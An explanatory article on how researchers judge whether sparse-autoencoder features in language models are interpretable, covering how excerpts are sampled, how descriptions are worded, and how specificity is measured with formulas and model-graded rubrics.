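# Judging whether a learned feature is interpretable: specificity, simple and complex concepts, and human ratings

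## What a learned feature is and what there is to judge

A learned feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activity, together with a number that gives how strongly the direction is present at each position of the input. An automatic procedure finds thousands or millions of features at a time, without anyone specifying what they should stand for. A feature is interpretable if a person can state what it responds to and the statement holds up under testing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. One of these features responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to references to it in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages.

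Researchers want such features because nobody designs the inside of a neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. With a dictionary of well-described features, a researcher could see which concepts are active while the model works on a text, watch for a particular concept, or change the model's behaviour by turning one up or down. All of these uses depend on accurate descriptions.

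### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a series of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has an attention step and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP transforms each token's list separately. By the middle of the network, the list for the word "bridge" therefore also carries information about the words before it. A neuron is one number in the longer list that the MLP computes as an intermediate step.

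Reading this activity one neuron at a time mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts rather than just one, as a monosemantic neuron would. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to ask for web pages) and Korean text. An older image model, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The 512-neuron model does represent Arabic script, but the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

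The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in a single number. Suppose each feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other, and the network stores the first minus the second. A positive value then indicates the first feature, and a negative value indicates the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. With p at 1%, that is one input in ten thousand, and reading the number this way recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. Three features fit similarly into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Most concepts are absent from most text, so features that share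 dimensions rarely interfere with each other.

For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. One is rotation. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Another is that a polysemantic neuron can give a lower loss. In a thought experiment by Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of input that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for one kind only, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses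 between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training will favour the polysemantic neuron. No analysis of the neuron's output could then separate the two kinds of input, because the output is the same for both. So when an extracted feature mixes two concepts, the extraction may have failed to separate them, or the network itself may have merged them.

### The sparse autoencoder

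To look for directions instead of neurons, researchers train a second, simpler network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activity of the first. It rewrites the list of numbers at each token as a sum:

activity ≈ bias + Σ (strength of feature × direction of feature)

The bias is a list of numbers that is the same for every token. Each direction is also a fixed list, as long as the activity, and together the directions form the dictionary. Only the strengths change from token to token. The SAE computes each strength by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the activity, adding a constant, and replacing any negative result with zero. This strength is the feature's activation, and the feature is off when it is zero.

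The dictionary usually has far more directions than the activity has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for 512 neurons, trained on 8 billion activity lists. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active per token on average. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity. No feature represents the part of the activity that a reconstruction leaves out, so assessing the features cannot cover it.

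Training adjusts the directions and the weights to make one quantity small:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of strengths

The first term is smaller when the copy is more accurate. The second is a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero, and the constant λ sets its weight. In an invented example, the activity is just two numbers, (3.0, 4.1), the bias is zero, λ is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using (1, 0) at strength 3.0 and (0, 1) at strength 4.1 copies the activity exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71. Using (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5 gives (3.0, 4.0), with an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.50, for a lower total of 0.51. These totals would be the same whether the direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for the Golden Gate Bridge or for nothing anyone could name.

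Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, but their training objectives still do not measure whether a feature is meaningful. A Top-k SAE keeps only the k largest strengths at each token, and a JumpReLU SAE sets to zero any strength below a threshold that it learns for each feature. Barez and colleagues explain that the original penalty also lowers the strengths of features that are clearly present, which Top-k avoids. Strengths from different kinds of SAE are therefore hard to compare directly.

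Templeton and colleagues call their objective "only a proxy" for interpretability, and say they do not know how to tell whether they have struck the right balance between accuracy and sparsity. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a better metric and tried measuring the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but the results did not generally match their own impression of which features made sense. They relied instead on several kinds of evidence, listing inspection by eye first.

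The difficulty is worse because the feature comes before the concept. A researcher who trains a classifier to detect mentions of dogs has named the concept beforehand and can count the errors. An SAE produces the feature first, and matching it to a concept is "a separate challenge", as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*. They regard this as the method's strength, since it can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but it also leaves no predefined concept to check the feature against. Barez and colleagues also report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features come back, although frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable. A judgment about a feature therefore applies to one direction in one trained SAE.

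### What an assessor sees

The interface that Bricken and colleagues published with their features shows the kind of evidence an assessor works from. It consists mainly of text excerpts in which the tokens where the feature is active are shaded, darker for stronger activation. It also includes a histogram of the feature's activation strengths and a list of the output tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next.

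In a one-layer model, you can calculate which tokens a feature promotes almost directly from the weights. Multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that lead to the output gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, up to a correction for normalisation. In a deeper model, this calculation is less accurate because later layers also change the feature's effect on the output.

One of the 4,096 features is active on long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T, and it promotes tokens such as AGT and GCC. The excerpts and promoted tokens both point clearly to DNA sequences. For other features, the promoted tokens provide information that the excerpts don't. One feature is most active on the word "the" in mathematical prose and promotes nouns like "denominator". It is also active on adjectives such as "special", where a noun phrase follows too, although this activity can look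 like noise at first. Another feature is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citation codes, and promotes the full stop that comes next in the code. It would look like a punctuation feature if judged by its output alone.

Excerpts that share no wording can also leave it unclear whether a feature is interpretable. Peng and colleagues reproduce the texts behind a feature labelled "Byzantine Empire". One mentions the Blues and Greens in Constantinople, another the Eastern Roman Empire, and others are in French and Spanish. The judgment depends partly on the reader's knowledge, since readers who know the history see the link at once but others might call the feature incoherent.

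### Dead, rare and very common features

Before anyone reads an excerpt, researchers usually exclude some features based on feature density, the share of tokens on which a feature's activation is above zero. A feature that never fires is called dead and has no examples to judge. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. They excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary, leaving 3,636 features.

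Dead features can be left out without argument. The argument for leaving out very rare ones is based on a pattern in the densities. In many of the dictionaries the densities formed two clusters, which in one run were at about one token in ten million and one in a hundred thousand. The team's informal impression was that almost all the features in the more common cluster were interpretable and almost none in the rarer one were, and they thought the rarer cluster was an artefact of SAE training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the work on another one-layer model, reported in a comment published with the paper that over half of the features there fell into a rare cluster. Nearly all of these rare features detected the same direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The direction reappeared when Nanda trained SAEs with other random seeds, which suggested that it came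 from the model rather than from SAE training, though Nanda could not say what it meant.

Whether a feature counts as "dead" also depends on how much text one checks. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire over ten million tokens. A feature that fires at random, on average once every ten million tokens, has a 37% chance of never firing in such a sample. By their definition, about 2% of the features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The share of dead features depends on the geometry of the model's activity as well as the size of the dictionary. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical SAEs had almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins.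 A few dimensions with very large values can shift the average activity so far from zero that features pointing the opposite way are already dead when training starts.

A strict cut-off for how often a feature must fire can discard good features. Barez and colleagues mention 0.01% of inputs as a possible threshold for calling a feature dead, but warn that it should vary with the setting. In the run described above, that threshold would remove the interpretable cluster, which fires on about one token in a hundred thousand. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between density and interpretability in an SAE trained on a model that reads chest X-rays. One of the SAE's clearest features, for a raised half of the diaphragm, was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%. Predictions of when it would fire,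 based on its description, scored 0.97 out of 1. At the other extreme are dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) rejects the view that these are failures of training.

If 65% of the features in a dictionary are dead and assessors find 90% of the living ones interpretable, then 31.5% of the whole dictionary is interpretable. Both the 90% and the 31.5% are correct, but a report that gives only one of them, without the rule for which features were excluded, is hard to compare with other reports.

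### The questions

For the features they examined in detail, Bricken and colleagues tried to show five things: that the feature fires only in the supposed context, that it fires whenever that context is present, that it has a fitting effect on the output, that no single neuron does the same job, and that a similar feature appears in a second model. Templeton and colleagues tried to show only the first and third. One of these claims can be true of a feature when another is false. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if the feature can be described well in words. They grade claims about features on six levels, from showing only that information is present to giving an account that predicts what the network will do in new cases.

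Failure to find a description is weaker evidence than it looks. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description, so a feature that defeats every assessor could still do regular work inside the model. What an assessment can settle is whether people can understand the feature, and for that it has to answer these questions, in this order:

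1. What does the feature respond to? The answer is a description, usually a sentence or less, which someone writes after looking at examples.
2. How reliable is the description in each direction? Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. A feature that fired on half of all mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on nothing else would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 50%.
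3. Is it a word or a concept? A feature that fires on the token "bridge" and one that follows the idea of a bridge across languages can share most of their English examples.
4. Do independent raters agree? One person's confident reading may rest on knowledge, or on wishful thinking, that others do not share.
5. Does the model use the feature? Training an SAE involves only the activity at one place in the network, so a feature could mirror a regularity in the text that has no bearing on what the model goes on to write.

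## Choosing the examples and writing the description

A feature that fires on one token in a hundred thousand is active about 1,000 times in 100 million tokens of text. An assessor reads perhaps ten to forty excerpts containing these activations, so the description depends heavily on which ones they read. It also depends on which texts they use as examples of the feature being off, and on how much of each text they see.

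### Sampling the activation range

The quickest method is to sort the excerpts by activation and read those with the highest. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced studies of descriptions typically test only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes their results unreliable.

Other methods cover more of the range. For a blinded rating on a 14-point rubric, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled evenly from them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) sorted the active excerpts by strength and drew the same number from each decile. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used the ten strongest excerpts and five drawn with probability proportional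 to their strength.

These methods give very different samples, because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with strengths up to 11. On 600 of them the strength is below 1 and averages 0.4, on 390 it is between 1 and 10 and averages 3, and on ten it is above 10 and averages 10.5. The sample would then contain, on average:

| Method | Below 1 (600 tokens) | 1 to 10 (390 tokens) | Above 10 (10 tokens) |
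|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 11 equal intervals | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Deciles | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Weighted by strength | 16% | 77% | 7% |

Sampling from equal intervals of activation strength is good for finding the strength at which a description stops fitting, but it heavily overrepresents rare strong activations. Sampling from deciles reflects how the feature usually behaves, so most of the examples are weak activations, where the pattern is often least clear. Weighting by strength favours the activations likely to affect the output most, but it can miss a second meaning that appears only at low strength.

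The difference matters even for a clean feature. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. Across their features, the stronger activation intervals also fitted the descriptions better than the weaker ones. The researchers suggest that a feature may point at a slight angle to the correct direction, which would produce stray weak activations.

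To compare the methods, Paulo and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of more than 500 features. A language model then used each description to judge which of 200 texts activated the feature. Half of the texts activated it, ten from each decile. The median accuracy was 72% for descriptions written from the strongest examples and 74% for those written from deciles or from random active examples. Descriptions assigned at random scored 51%.

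The gap is small on average, but it was much larger for individual features, and either sample could give the better description. The model wrote a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, from the strongest examples of one feature. Examples from the whole range also included "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a description covering these raised accuracy from 74% to 93%. Another feature responded to food, often leftovers. The strongest examples led to a description with 89% accuracy, while the wider sample led to a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, with 54% accuracy. It therefore makes sense to form a hypothesis from the strongest examples and then check it against weaker ones. Reading many more examples helps little. Accuracy was 71% with ten examples, 74% with 40 and 73% with 60.

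### Why the strongest examples mislead

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest activations, so Bricken and colleagues sampled excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths. For example, if a neuron responds to citations with strengths up to 10 and to Korean text with strengths up to 6, its top twenty excerpts may all be citations.

The strongest examples can also share a pattern that has little to do with the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron they chose, they looked at the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most.

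On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, a character took something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these collections could have written a confident description of the neuron, but each collection would have led to a different description.

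Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and 14% of the random draws. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which have no special role in the network.

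Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's final layer, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections occupy different regions of that space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between collections. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. The six annotators recorded between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

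The experiment used neurons and directions in an older model, not SAE features, which are inactive on most text and may be less prone to the illusion. But the choice of text also affects SAE features. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one 131,000-feature SAE never fired on 10 million tokens from the RedPajama collection. Only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their random draws are also worth copying because they show how often an assessor finds a pattern where there is none.

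### Examples where the feature is off

A description also has to exclude texts on which the feature doesn't fire. Random texts are the simplest source of these, but they make the test easy to pass. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of a dataset, so a random text usually differs from the activating ones in topic, wording and style. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing on random texts cannot show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in one context. The word will rarely occur in the random texts, so a description that leaves out the context will still pass.

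Near misses, which are inactive examples that closely resemble the active ones, make a harder test. They may use the same word in another context or cover the same topic in other words. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* describes a way to find such sentences and reports that they expose wrong descriptions more effectively. In an intruder test, a rater has to pick out the one example that does not activate the feature, and the choice of that example also determines how hard the test is.

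Examples can also come from texts that activate a similar feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted the labels that experts had written for 722 features in two small language models. The experts had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns", sometimes with a note that the feature was active in algebra or in scientific text. The label may be accurate for all 101, but it doesn't distinguish between them. McCann proposes collecting texts that activate either a feature or a neighbour that often fires on the same texts, but not both. A judge must then use only the description to choose the text that activates the feature. If both features respond to plural nouns, a judge given the label "plural nouns" will do no better than guessing.

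McCann's count somewhat overstates the problem, because the 101 features come from 18 different places in the two models, and a network may well represent plural nouns in several layers. A shared label is more troubling when two features come from the same dictionary and fire on different texts. Near misses are also rare in ordinary text, so a report should give accuracy on near misses and accuracy on random text separately.

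### How much context to show

Because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the cause of an activation may be outside the excerpt. If a feature fires on doses in veterinary texts, a short excerpt might show "5 mg twice daily" but not the title that mentions dogs. The assessor would then describe the feature as "drug doses".

Tian and colleagues cut each activating text down to ten tokens on either side of the active one, and many features no longer fired on their own shortened examples. They kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of the shortened versions. These rules excluded 35% of features on average in SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 features. In GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, they excluded 51% at 65,000 features and 79% at 1 million. Some of those features were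 excluded for being too rare, so the share lost to shortening alone is smaller. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may favour simpler features. Any score computed after filtering applies only to the features that remain.

Paulo and colleagues used excerpts of 32 tokens and found that changing this length slightly made little difference to the scores. This is weak evidence that short excerpts are long enough, because a few features that depend on distant text would barely change the median. Paulo and colleagues expected such features to get poor descriptions. The amount of text the model processes at a time also matters when collecting activations. The share of features that never fired on RedPajama fell from 15% to 5% when the model processed 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 256.

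As a check, the assessor can run the model on the excerpt alone. If the feature no longer fires, they can restore the earlier text bit by bit until it does. The words that make the feature fire again probably belong in the description.

### Wording the description

A description is useful only if some text could prove it wrong. "Important words in context" fails this test because it fits almost any excerpt. The filter in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating descriptions, flags words such as "things" and "terms". It accepts a list only if the items share a single property, because other lists can hide that a feature is polysemantic. It also gives no credit for naming the topic of the whole sentence, since the feature may fire on only one word.

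A description should include what the active tokens have in common and where they occur. It also helps to name something similar that should not activate the feature. For example, the DNA feature in the one-layer model could be described as "long strings of the letters A, C, G and T in genetic sequences, but not other strings of capitals". A list of stock-market symbols would test whether the feature stays inactive on other strings of capitals.

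If a description is too broad, some texts that match it won't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with the public label "web development instructions". None of the texts written to match the label activated it, because it responds to code in the Dart programming language. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

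Existing text does not always reveal that a description is too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the description "belt". The description did well on samples of natural text, probably because few of them mentioned any other kind of belt. The error became clear when a language model wrote new sentences about belts and the feature hardly responded.

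A description can also be too narrow and leave some activations unexplained, as "buffer" did with Buffy. An assessor who looks only at the strongest examples will not see these activations. Broadening the description to cover everything doesn't solve this, as the sentence about prepositions showed.

Sometimes rewording a description won help, because the fault is in the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) distinguishes faulty descriptions from faulty features. A description may miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, or a pattern in the context, such as the topic or tone, and a better description can fix either problem. The feature itself is at fault when its examples have nothing in common, or when it and another feature divide one concept arbitrarily between them. To help tell whether the description or the feature is at fault, the system compares descriptions from three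 independent language-model explainers. Kim and colleagues warn that the explainers may agree because they share a bias, so people still check the examples.

### Three descriptions of one feature

Suppose the ten strongest excerpts of an invented feature all mention watermelon. The descriptions "watermelon", "fruit" and "food" fit all ten. They make different predictions about other texts:

| Text | "Watermelon" | "Fruit" | "Food" | Measured activation |
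|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cut the watermelon into wedges. | on | on | on | 9.0 |
| He peeled a mango over the sink. | off | on | on | 2.1 |
| She buttered the toast. | off | off | on | 0 |
| The train left at noon. | off | off | off | 0 |

The watermelon and train sentences fit all three descriptions. An assessor who relies on the strongest examples and random text will probably see only sentences of these two kinds. If one text in a thousand mentions food, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no food, and "food" will then look as good as "watermelon". The mango sentence, which could turn up in a sample from the whole activation range, rules out "watermelon". To rule out "food", the assessor has to look for the toast sentence, because the feature doesn't activate on it.

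A single mango example is weak evidence, since an activation of 2.1 might be noise. If apples, grapes and peaches also activate the feature, "fruit, most strongly watermelon" is a better description than "fruit", because it also predicts which fruit activates the feature most. If they don't, "fruit" is too broad. Either way, the assessor has now fitted the description to these sentences, so the next test needs new sentences.

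## Measuring specificity: is the concept there when the feature fires?

To test a description on new text, an assessor can start with the tokens on which the feature fires. Specificity is the share of these tokens at which the described concept is present:

specificity = P(concept present | feature active)

Bricken and colleagues were especially careful in measuring specificity because they consider it more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity. If a feature fires only in one rare context, it can't also be responding to unrelated inputs such as Korean text and academic citations. A feature that misses some instances of a concept may still respond only to that concept, while other features respond to the instances it misses.

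### Specificity and precision

Statisticians call this quantity precision. They use "specificity" for the true-negative rate, which is the share of tokens without the concept on which the feature is off. For a rare feature the two numbers are very different. Suppose that 1,300 tokens in a sample of 1,000,000 belong to the concept, and that the feature fires on 1,000 tokens, 810 of them correctly:

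| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 490 | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity, as interpretability researchers use the word, is 810 / 1,000, or 81%. The true-negative rate is 998,510 / 998,700, or 99.98%. It would still be 99.90% if all 1,000 activations were wrong, because almost every token has neither the concept nor an activation. Accuracy, the share of all tokens on which the feature and the concept agree, has the same weakness. It is 99.93% here and would be 99.87% for a feature that never fired.

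Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by making good descriptions worse. They took the concept that best fitted a unit, such as a neuron, and either removed half of its labels at random or doubled their number by labelling random inputs. A reliable measure should fall in both cases. Accuracy fell for only 24% of units when they removed labels and for 70% when they added them.

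The same paper uses a third name, recall, for P(concept present | feature active). In its framework, the description predicts when the feature is active, so a token where the feature is active but the concept is absent counts as a miss rather than a false alarm. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking the formula as well as the name.

### Narrow and vague descriptions

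Researchers also call a description specific when it is narrow. For example, the 14-point rubric of Bricken and colleagues gives up to three points for how specific the rater's interpretation is. A narrow description tends to score lower on P(concept present | feature active) because fewer inputs fit it. A description as broad as "text" would score 100% for every feature in a language model.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets fires on the dogs and the cat. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three of those pictures, so both have a specificity of 100%. In their test with added labels, specificity didn't drop for any unit, because extra labels can't make a description fit fewer of the active inputs.

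Comparing specificity with the base rate, the share of all inputs that fit the description, exposes the vague description:

| Description | Active pictures that fit | All pictures that fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 33% | 2 |
| Cat | 33% | 17% | 2 |
| Pet | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| Animal | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A ratio of 1 means the concept is no more common among the active inputs than anywhere else. The ratio rules out "animal" but can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Specificity can, because it falls when a description leaves out some of the active inputs. Reporting both numbers guards against descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. Correlation, which combines specificity and sensitivity in one number, passed both of the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

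For features in language models, the base rate should be measured on the same text as the activations. If 90% of that text is in English, a feature that fires at random will have a specificity of about 90% for "English text".

### Testing for the concept with a formula

To measure specificity, someone or something has to decide whether the concept is present at each active token. For a few concepts, a formula can do this. Bricken and colleagues wrote formulas for four features of their one-layer model, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols). Each formula gives a string of tokens s a log-likelihood ratio:

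score = log [ P(s | context) / P(s) ]

The score is positive if the string is more probable in the context than in the training data as a whole. For P(s), the researchers multiplied the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. For P(s | DNA), they treated DNA as a random sequence in which A, C, G and T each have a probability of 1/4.

Suppose a string of six such letters consists of two tokens, and each makes up one in 100,000 tokens of the data. Then P(s | DNA) is (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096, and P(s) is 1 in 10 billion. The string is about 2.4 million times more probable as DNA, and the score is 14.7. The researchers always scored at least two tokens together for DNA, because a single token such as CAT also occurs in ordinary text.

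Scripts are simpler, because Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, puts Arabic characters in their own blocks. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The researchers set the numerator to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to one in ten billion if any character is not. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the data, so an all-Arabic string gets a ratio of about 770. Some Arabic characters are split across two tokens. For each of these partial-character tokens, the numerator is the share of the token's occurrences that belong to Arabic script. Earlier tokens can also influence an activation, so the researchers scored several strings ending at the active token and kept the highest score.

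By this test, 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active are in Arabic script, about 620 times the base rate of 0.13%. When the feature is at its weakest, the share is 25%, which is still about 190 times the base rate.

The overall specificity of 81% also limits how many of the activations can be very weak. If the weak activations had a specificity of 25% and the rest had the 98% found above a strength of 5, the weak ones would make up about 23% of the total. So the weak, noisy activations are a minority for this feature, which is not true of every feature.

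### When the test is at fault

A formula only approximates the concept, so some of the disagreement between formula and feature comes from errors in the formula. Bricken and colleagues found that the correlation between a feature's activation and its formula was 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The low correlation for base64 doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is bad.

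If a feature and a concept are both rare, and each is treated as simply on or off, the correlation between them is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity. In the table of a million tokens above, specificity is 81%, sensitivity is 62%, and the correlation is 0.71. A feature with perfect specificity would have a correlation of only 0.38 if the test found the concept on seven times as many tokens as the feature fired on. The published correlations also take activation strength into account, so this rule is only a rough guide to them.

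Something like this happened with base64. The formula accepts any string made of the right 64 characters, provided it is unusual enough in the training data. It therefore accepts hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F. The model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature does not fire on it, which lowers the correlation. Bricken and colleagues think the formula's breadth explains most of the low correlation. When they coloured the histogram of the feature's activations by the formula's score, the feature looked quite specific to base64.

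The DNA formula has the opposite fault of being too strict. It rejects the sequence TGG AGT because of the space. It also rejects the punctuation in 5'-TCT, where the feature fires just before the DNA letters. The researchers checked random examples at several activation strengths, and in all but two of the cases where the feature and formula disagreed, the feature did indicate a DNA sequence. A formula that is too strict makes specificity look lower than it is, while one that is too broad can hide false activations by counting them as correct.

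For Hebrew, both the feature and the formula lower the correlation. The feature fires weakly on other languages with scripts of their own, which makes it less specific. It also fires strongly on spaces and punctuation inside Hebrew text, and the formula counts these as wrong because the characters don't belong to the Hebrew block. Another feature fires on the first half of many Hebrew characters, which lowers the correlation further but is a matter of sensitivity.

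Reading the disagreements is the only way to tell these cases apart. A handful of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, all ten random examples that activated the DNA feature above a strength of 6 were DNA sequences, but a feature with a true specificity of 74% would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

Few concepts can be written as a formula. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these features because they were easy to analyse, and that it would be difficult to write a test for a concept like text about fantasy games.

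### Rating relevance from 0 to 3

For Claude 3 Sonnet, whose features are often more abstract, Templeton and colleagues replaced the formula with a language model. They gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, a feature's description and a text in which the feature was active, with the active token highlighted. The model then graded how well the description fitted. For a feature with the description "the Golden Gate Bridge", the grades work like this (the examples are invented):

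| Grade | Meaning | Example of highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The description cleanly identifies the highlighted text | "Bridge" in "we cycled over the Golden Gate Bridge" |
| 2 | The description is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words near it | "Alcatraz" in a list of things to see in San Francisco |
| 1 | The description is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlight | "breakfast" in a travel diary that mentions the bridge a paragraph earlier |
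| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole text | "onions" in a soup recipe |

The rubric includes a rough base-rate comparison, since a text scores 0 if it is no more relevant to the description than ordinary internet text.

Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. For all four features, the model rated the texts with the strongest activations as highly consistent with the description. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate feature are nearly all references to the bridge. At lower strengths, the feature also fires on related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments, and the ratings fall. Judging by the published distribution, an activation of median strength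 appears to get a 0.

Templeton and colleagues chose the four features because they had straightforward interpretations, and say they aren't representative of the dictionary. They also had randomly chosen features rated on the same rubric, and these were significantly more specific than neurons from the preceding layer. This supports the claim that SAE features are an improvement on neurons, but it doesn't establish how many features in the dictionary are as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

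Calculating a single specificity from the grades requires deciding which grades count as "concept present". Suppose a model gives 400 activations a 0, 200 a 1, 150 a 2 and 250 a 3. Specificity is 25% if only a 3 counts, 40% if a 2 also counts, and 60% if a 1 does too. Counting a 1 sets a low bar, because it requires only a vague connection to the concept. Templeton and colleagues avoided this choice by publishing the distribution of grades at each activation strength.

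Later rubrics treat the middle grades differently. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a language model to grade how well each text matches the description as 0, 1 or 2, then discards every text graded 1. It uses the remaining texts to compute purity, the average precision with which the description separates activating from non-activating texts. Discarding the 1s makes the labels cleaner, but it also excludes borderline texts, which are probably common among a feature's weak activations.

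*Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, uses a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how consistently a feature's activating texts share a pattern. A language model reads several of these texts together and gives a 5 for a clear pattern without exceptions, a 4 if one or two examples deviate, and a 1 if there is no discernible pattern. The rating doesn't use a description of the feature, so a feature can get a 5 even if its published description is wrong. Readers also can't tell from the single grade whether the exceptions all occur where the feature fires weakly.

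### Why specificity falls at weak strengths

In both of Anthropic's studies, the features became less specific as their activation weakened. Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations, only some of which would count against the features.

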